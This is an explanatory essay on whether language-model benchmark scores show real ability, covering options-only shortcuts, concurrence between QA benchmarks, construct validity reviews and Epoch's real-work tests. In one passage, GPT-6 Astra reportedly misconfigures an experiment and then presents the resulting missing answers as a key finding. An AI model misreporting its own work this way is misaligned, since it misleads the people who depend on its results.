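Many tests of language models have no passage, only a question and a list of options, so the partial-input test is to hide the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open models a few examples of the format, then tested them this way on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest lead was 33 points, on HellaSwag, where the model must choose how a described scene continues.

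They checked whether the models had memorised the tests by showing them each question with four blank or identical options, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. None did much better than always choosing the most common correct letter. When they asked a model to guess the missing question and then answer it, the model did about as well as with the options alone. They examined 43 successful cases in which the guessed question made sense, and in 42% of them it had the same meaning as the real one.

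Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went further and trained a small language model to pick the right option without the question. Its accuracy on items it hadn't trained on, in per cent, was:

| Benchmark | Random guess | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 41 |
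| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected subset of HellaSwag) | 25 | 93 |

Training can teach a model to use cues in the options that it may not use otherwise. Without this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options. A language model wrote MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell from the right one. GoldenSwag's designers had reduced the score that models got from the options alone when simply prompted, but a trained model scored even higher on GoldenSwag than on the original HellaSwag.

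A model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always using a shortcut, though. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the reasoning that models wrote before choosing an answer. In one item, a model chose a car engine because the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, all belong in a kitchen. The hidden question was about exothermic reactions, and when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose wrongly. That was a shortcut, but the models more often recalled facts about the options or worked out the missing question. On ARC, a school science test, when models guessed the question, their guesses matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly. This evidence is only suggestive, because written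 reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 12 benchmarks, counts an item as having a shortcut only if models answer it without seeing the question and fail to reconstruct the question from the options. On TruthfulQA, this stricter count reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. It is fairer to the models, but it understates the benchmark's flaws. If the options reveal the question, the item may still test knowledge, but it no longer tests whether a model can read the question.

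Deleting the items that one model can answer without the question can leave many that other models can still answer. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each item's options in eight random orders without the question, and Ovcharov removed the items it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% on the same items, also without the question.

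Some of the weaker models' apparent success came from favoring one letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29.0% of the items, so this habit alone would have given it 28.7%. GPT-5.6 had hardly any letter preference, so the 26.5 points it scored above what that preference would have given it must come from the content of the options.

One item is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one has "various" in place of "minor". Someone who knows the Civil Code will recognise the correct phrase without seeing the question. This takes some legal knowledge, but less than the exam is supposed to require. Ovcharov found no evidence that the models were remembering the published answers. In LEXam, another law benchmark, the options didn't reveal the answers without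 the question, because they are all of the form "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question.

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options instead. The model answers in its own words, and a second model compares the answer with the reference. On a set of mathematics problems, this method's agreement with a rule-based check of the answers was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.26 for multiple-choice scoring. Using this method on other benchmarks changed the rankings of several models. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test on long online discussions, removing the options lowered accuracy by 7.6 points but left 18 models in almost the same order.

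## What a benchmark score can and cannot support

Researchers use benchmark scores to decide which of two methods is better, and as evidence that a system has an ability such as reading comprehension. A test can rank methods well and still be poor evidence of an ability, because a flaw that raises every system's score may leave their order unchanged. CNN/Daily Mail was a fairly good guide to better methods, even though its scores never supported the claim its designers made for them.

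### Do different tests prefer the same methods?

In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared how 32 question-answering benchmarks rank 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020. A modelling approach is a network design together with a way of training it. The team trained and tested each approach separately on each benchmark, using that benchmark's own training and test questions.

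Two benchmarks have high concurrence if they rank the approaches similarly. For an approach a drawn at random from the set A, let P₁ and P₂ be its scores on benchmarks B₁ and B₂:

P₁ = EVAL(a, B₁), P₂ = EVAL(a, B₂)

CONCUR(B₁, B₂; A, EVAL) = CORR(P₁, P₂)

EVAL is the scoring rule, here the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly. CORR is a correlation, and the figures below use Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs of approaches that both benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If one benchmark gives three approaches 60, 70 and 80 and another gives them 50, 65 and 62, two pairs are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

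As a rough guideline, Liu and colleagues call a τ above 0.8 high. The table gives some of their results. Natural Questions consists of real search queries paired with Wikipedia passages.

| | SQuAD | NewsQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Children's Book Test (two subsets) | 0.85 and 0.88 | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.78 and 0.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.87 | – | 0.82 |
| CNN | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
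| DROP | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Twenty approaches make 190 pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.82 means that CNN and SQuAD rank about 173 of those pairs in the same order and 17 in the opposite order. Someone who chose between two of these approaches by their CNN scores would have picked the one that did better on SQuAD about nine times in ten. CNN's rankings match SQuAD's slightly better than DROP's do, although people wrote DROP's questions and a script made CNN's. CNN's agreement is lowest with NewsQA, which is odd because NewsQA uses the same news articles.

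Liu and colleagues trace CNN's lower figures to a pair of outliers, two versions of a network called DocumentReader that did poorly on CNN. They suspect that some of its text preparation suits only SQuAD. The explanation is at least arithmetically possible, since 37 of the 190 pairs include one of the two versions, more than enough to cover all 17 disagreements with SQuAD. (Danqi Chen, who had led the Stanford analysis of CNN, also led the work on DocumentReader.)

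Agreement is easier to reach than it sounds because the approaches vary so widely. Ten of the 20 were pre-trained, meaning they started from a language model such as BERT. On SQuAD, these scored between 81.5% and 89.1%, and the other ten between 64.9% and 73.0%. A benchmark that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the approaches within each group at random would still have a τ of about 0.53 with SQuAD. CNN's τ was much higher, so it must also have ordered many of the approaches within each group as SQuAD did.

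The team also used a slightly modified version of the CNN dataset. They trained on 100,000 questions to save computation and removed the list of candidate answers, so a system had to pick the answer from the whole article.

### Ranking methods with random words

Liu and colleagues built FuzzySyntheticQA to find out how little language a test can contain and still rank methods correctly. Each passage is 150 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 68,429, and the answer is a random word in the passage. To make the question, a program copies up to ten words around the answer, blanks out the answer, replaces some of the others with related words, moves words by up to three places and drops about a fifth of them.

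One passage contains the sequence "Pilgrims chop Prosser draftsmanship 203", and the answer is "chop". The question replaces "draftsmanship" with "airmanship" and "203" with "286", and swaps their order. The passage has no meaning to understand, so a system can only look for the place whose neighbouring words most resemble those around the blank.

This test still ranked the ten approaches without pre-training in an order close to SQuAD's, probably because recognising similar wording helps on nearly every reading test. An approach that learns to do this better therefore scores higher on all of them. That would also explain why BiDAF, a network designed for SQuAD, did so well on CNN.

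Pre-training did not raise scores on FuzzySyntheticQA. A researcher who relied on this test in 2018 would have concluded that BERT was no better than earlier networks. Using real Wikipedia passages instead of random words did not help, since τ for the pre-trained approaches was −0.19, a weak negative correlation. The way the program made the questions was therefore part of the problem.

Another artificial benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, ranked both groups well. Its passages are ungrammatical lists of 50 facts from Wikidata, a public database. One fact reads "Mae C. Jemison award received Rachel Carson Award", and the question is "Rachel Carson Award honor received by XXXXX". The program that generates the benchmark picks different names for the same person or relation, sometimes reverses the relation (from "employer" to "employee"), and sometimes replaces a thing with its category, so that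 NASA becomes "space agency". A system has to know that these expressions are connected, which it probably learns in pre-training. Without the alternative names, all the approaches scored almost perfectly, so the test could no longer rank them.

A shallow test can therefore be used to identify better methods, as long as the methods differ in something that improves scores on both that test and others. Recognising paraphrase improved scores on the CNN questions, and much of the progress in 2016 was in that skill.

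### When the order stops carrying over

The artificial bAbI tasks, which require skills such as counting and tracking objects, did not rank the approaches as SQuAD did. With 900 training examples per task, an approach usually scored either near 100% or near chance. With 9,000, almost all approaches scored near 100% on almost every task. bAbI arguably requires more reasoning than FuzzySyntheticQA, which requires none, but a test can't rank methods that all get the same score. CNN would also have failed to rank networks once enough of them reached its ceiling.

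ReCoRD is another fill-in-the-blank dataset. Its designers removed every question that a strong network without pre-training could answer. ReCoRD's ranking of approaches agreed poorly with SQuAD's for approaches weaker than that network, but agreed well for stronger ones.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a method that works on one benchmark also works on another after retraining. They did not test whether an already trained system does well on a new benchmark, and they note that a system trained only on SQuAD does badly on others. Most language models in 2026 answer benchmark questions without any training on that benchmark, so these correlations don't apply directly to their scores. The designers of all 20 approaches had also tried them on SQuAD, which may have made the approaches more alike than a wider selection would have been.

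### From a score to an ability

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because nobody can observe traits such as intelligence directly. They call the trait or ability a test is supposed to measure a construct, and the degree to which the test measures it construct validity. Evidence of construct validity includes that the test covers the important parts of the ability, and that its results agree more with those of other tests of the same ability than with those of tests of different abilities.

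The last condition affects how to interpret the concurrence figures. SQuAD mostly requires finding one sentence, and HotpotQA is supposed to require facts from two articles, yet the two rank methods almost identically (τ = 0.92). This agreement is convenient for choosing a method, but if the tests measured clearly different abilities, one would expect some methods to do well on only one of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that nearly all these benchmarks require working out who did what to whom, or that improving at this goes along with improving at other things. A less flattering explanation is that HotpotQA may often test the same ability as SQuAD, since many of its questions can be answered from one paragraph.

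*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) argues that designers of reading tests should first decide what a system ought to know after reading a text. They seldom did this, and looked instead for questions that seemed difficult. The paper compares this to training to be a sprinter by doing whichever gym exercises look hard.

"To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension" proposes a definition of understanding a short story. A reader should be able to say where things are, what happens when, how events cause later ones, and why the characters act as they do. Test questions should then cover these points systematically. When the researchers wrote such questions for stories from RACE, a strong system of the time did far worse on them than on RACE's own exam questions.

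Their template isn't meant for news, but it shows how little the Clarkson item tests. A reader who understood the article could say that the BBC dropped Clarkson after an investigation, and that the investigation followed the alleged attack. The item requires only the name of a producer. A correct answer doesn't show whether a system knows the rest, and a million more items of the same type wouldn't either. The proposal's weakness is that somebody has to write a definition for every kind of text, and people may not agree on it.

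### Four criteria, and a case against hard questions

*What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) sets out four conditions for a good benchmark. A system that does well on it should also do well on the same task elsewhere. The reference answers should be correct and unambiguous. The test should be large and discriminating enough to detect any meaningful difference between systems. It should not reward systems for harmful social biases.

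By these standards, the CNN dataset fails most clearly on its answers, because the Stanford team thought a person could not reliably answer 25 of the 100 questions they sampled. It was large enough for most of the comparisons people made.

Bowman and Dahl also argued against adversarial data collection, a popular remedy in which designers keep only the questions that a current system gets wrong. This guarantees that the system scores low, but not that the test measures the intended ability, because the selection drops any part of that ability the system already has and keeps whatever happens to confuse it. ReCoRD's filter, for example, made the dataset a poor guide to all but the strongest methods.

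The selection also concentrates errors in the data. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and that the system's answer matches the reference on 90% of the sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones. Keeping only the questions where the two differ leaves 95 sound questions and 45 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 32%. Designers who know about this problem can check the remaining questions by hand.

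This argument is about how to build a benchmark. It has less force against HANS or the contrast sets, because their designers changed the text to expose a particular shortcut or a missing distinction, rather than choosing items that a system got wrong.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well the designers of newer benchmarks had dealt with construct validity. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 for papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. A language model screened the abstracts, and 29 specialists then read and coded the remaining 445 papers.

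| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which can mean many things. Some papers gave no definition, so about 41% of all the papers gave one that most people in the field would accept. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Data that was easy to get supplied all the questions for 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the questions for another 27.0%.

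These figures depend on judgement. A second reviewer checked 46 papers, and agreement between the first and second reviewers was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. A difference of a few points between two rows therefore means little, but the 16% for statistical tests is low even allowing for this disagreement.

The review ends with a checklist under eight headings. The last column of the table below applies the checklist to the CNN/Daily Mail test as its designers presented it in 2015.

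| Recommendation | What it asks of designers | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Say what it includes and what the test leaves out | Defined the task but not comprehension |
| Measure only that ability | Control for other skills that affect the score | Markers removed outside knowledge; word matching still worked |
| Choose representative items | Sample from the whole range of relevant questions | Took whatever facts the editors had summarised |
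| State the limits of reused data | Explain what changed and compare results | A new test made from summaries written for readers |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some items back and check whether models have seen them | Test articles were newer than the training articles |
| Use statistics | Report sample size and uncertainty | Large test sets |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether failures come from lacking the ability | A few printed examples |
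| Justify validity | Explain why the task measures the ability | Argued that only the passage could supply the answer |

The 2015 test does reasonably well on this checklist. It had large test sets, a sensible split by date and an explicit argument for its validity, which nearly half of the 445 later papers lacked. But the argument had a gap, and a designer could meet every item and still leave one like it, so the checklist works best as a set of questions for a sceptical reader. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, and ask designers to explain the ones they skip.

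They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its designers described as a way to probe informal reasoning. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but want a clearer account of how the problems relate to logical reasoning in general. They would also add reworded versions of the questions, private questions and an analysis of errors.

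Published benchmarks still vary a good deal in quality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has begun to review them. In an October batch, it rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### Estimating abilities from many scores

Reading each benchmark's documentation is slow, and a statistical model might reduce the work. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) starts from the idea that no single benchmark is reliable, but that many together may reveal models' underlying abilities.

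Social scientists infer abilities from test scores with the latent factor model, which treats each score as the result of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error and identifies the abilities from which scores rise and fall together. This works tolerably well for people. But language models differ enormously in size, and larger ones tend to do better on everything, so the main "ability" the analysis finds is largely a proxy for size. Computer scientists have another method, which condenses many benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict performance on new tasks. It accounts for the effect of scale but not for measurement error, and its main number is also a proxy for size.

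Kearns combines the two in what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model. Size influences the abilities, and the abilities produce the scores, with some error:

size → abilities → scores + error

The thesis reports that this fits results from a public leaderboard of open models more parsimoniously than a latent factor model does, and predicts scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than the computer scientists' method.

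The same problem could affect concurrence. Two benchmarks may rank methods similarly because both measure reading, or because methods with more pre-training score higher on both. Controlling for size is one way to distinguish these explanations.

Researchers cannot tell from scores alone what ability those scores reflect. Kearns appeals to the law of large numbers, but the errors of many measurements tend to cancel out only when they are independent. If ten reading tests all reward word matching, their average rewards it too, and an analysis of the scores will show one strong, stable factor that someone may label "comprehension". To discover the mistake, a researcher has to look at the questions or change them.

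### High on the index, short of the standard at work

Another way to check a score is to compare it with performance on the work it is supposed to predict. Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and has also tested models on its own staff's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of these tests. Six models received 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would have, and one attempt without help. The score is the share of the requirements for human work that the output met.

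Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because an employee who handed in any of this work would have had to redo or revise it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A benchmark question about how to set the limit might not have revealed this, because the mistake was failing to notice that something had gone wrong.

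Newer models did not meet the standard for employees in the November round either. Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and all six fell short, including the two at the top of the index. The index compares models with one another, so the top score may still be too low for a particular job.

A single index score can also hide differences between models, because it combines results from different subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject for the earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra scored 170, a record.

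Testing on real work also doesn't settle which model is better at work in general. The newsletter SemiAnalysis has its own collection of 206 professional tasks, GDPx, from 11 fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it was weak at software engineering. Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation, and the GDPx designers chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable. "Real work" is as broad a construct as "reading comprehension", and a score on a sample of it needs the same scrutiny.

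### An audit of CNN/Daily Mail

By 2018, researchers had done most of the checking for the 2015 test, but in separate papers, so the table combines their results. The claim being checked is that a good score on CNN shows reading comprehension. Each row starts with another way a system could have got that score.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result | What remains of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system knows the answer already | Replace names with markers and hide the article | 25.6% from the question alone, 77.8% with both | Most right answers depend on the article |
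| It picks a prominent name and ignores the question | Choose the most frequent name; train a network without the question | 33.2% and 38.3% | A good system must also use the question |
| It compares the words around the blank with those around each name | Build systems limited to such cues | 67.9% for the classifier, 68.4% for the five-word network | Scores up to about 68% are no evidence of anything more |
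| It finds one sentence and combines nothing | Read 100 questions | 2 needed several sentences | No support for combining distant facts |
| It guesses the habits of the data on defective questions | Estimate how many questions people could answer | 75 of 100, for a ceiling of roughly 79% | Small gains near the top may not be better reading |
| It recognises similar wording without regard to meaning | Add a misleading sentence | On SQuAD, a BiDAF ensemble fell from 80.0 to 34.2 F1 | Doubtful for BiDAF; the CNN scores can't decide it |

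The evidence for the last row comes from another dataset, SQuAD. BiDAF did well on both datasets, but the version that the added sentences fooled was trained on SQuAD, and a network may learn different patterns from different questions.

All six rows are consistent with the modest claim that a network scoring in the high seventies could usually find the place in an anonymised article that a one-sentence summary described, and could recognise the same statement there in other words. In 2015 that was a real advance, and useful for search. The broader claim about comprehension fails, including the idea that the networks were combining information from different parts of the text.

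### What the shortcut says about the system

The audit is mostly evidence about the test. The classifier's 67.9% shows that a system can answer many of the CNN questions by matching words, but it doesn't show that the Stanford neural reader, or any other system, only matched words. The two claims are easy to confuse because both make the score look less impressive.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the difference plain. Let C stand for "the system comprehends", M for "it only matches", and s for the score:

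P(C|s) / P(M|s) = [P(s|C) / P(s|M)] × [P(C) / P(M)]

The last fraction is what someone believed before seeing the score, and the bracket before it measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two possibilities looked equally likely at first, and that a system would reach 68% with probability 0.95 if it comprehends and 0.8 if it only matches words. The ratio is 1.19, so the score is weak evidence for comprehension, raising its probability from 50% to 54%.

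Now suppose the system also passes an altered-input test, which a comprehending system would pass with probability 0.9 and a matching one with probability 0.05. A pass is 18 times as likely from a comprehending system, so someone who started out 50% confident that the system comprehends should now be about 95% confident. A failure would instead have lowered that confidence to about 10%. Learning what a particular system does therefore takes a test on which comprehension and matching lead to different answers, and discovering a shortcut in the dataset isn't enough.

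Systems sometimes leave an available shortcut unused. In SNLI's sentence pairs, the second sentence alone was often enough to predict the correct label, but RoBERTa's predictions usually depended on the first sentence as well.

### The danger of claiming too little

Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned that researchers who want to correct exaggerated claims about language technology can end up exaggerating its failures. One of the paper's main examples is Jia and Liang's experiment with the misleading sentences about quarterbacks. Later papers kept citing it as if it described the state of the art, although it tested systems from 2017 or earlier and newer ones had done much better on the same test.

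Bowman's concern was partly practical. If the public and governments underestimate these systems, they will prepare badly for the harm capable systems can do. Researchers also lose credibility when people can try a system themselves and see that the criticism is out of date.

The Stanford analysis does not prove that language models only match words. It examined a dataset and two systems from 2016, and one of those systems got 39 of 41 paraphrase questions right. A decade later, GPT-5 answered 31 of 32 questions about a single sentence hidden in a million characters, even though the questions shared almost no words with the sentence.

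We can avoid underclaiming and still question a new high score. Jia and Liang published their method in 2017, so a model that passes the test today may have seen similar items in training. Such training helped BiDAF only with the kind of false sentences it had trained on. But BiDAF's failure doesn't show that a newer model has the same weakness, which has to be tested separately.

Epoch's results would be easy to misuse in the same way. They come from testing six models on one organisation's tasks, so they don't support the general claim that no model can do a researcher's job. The list of tasks also leaves out some of what the models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
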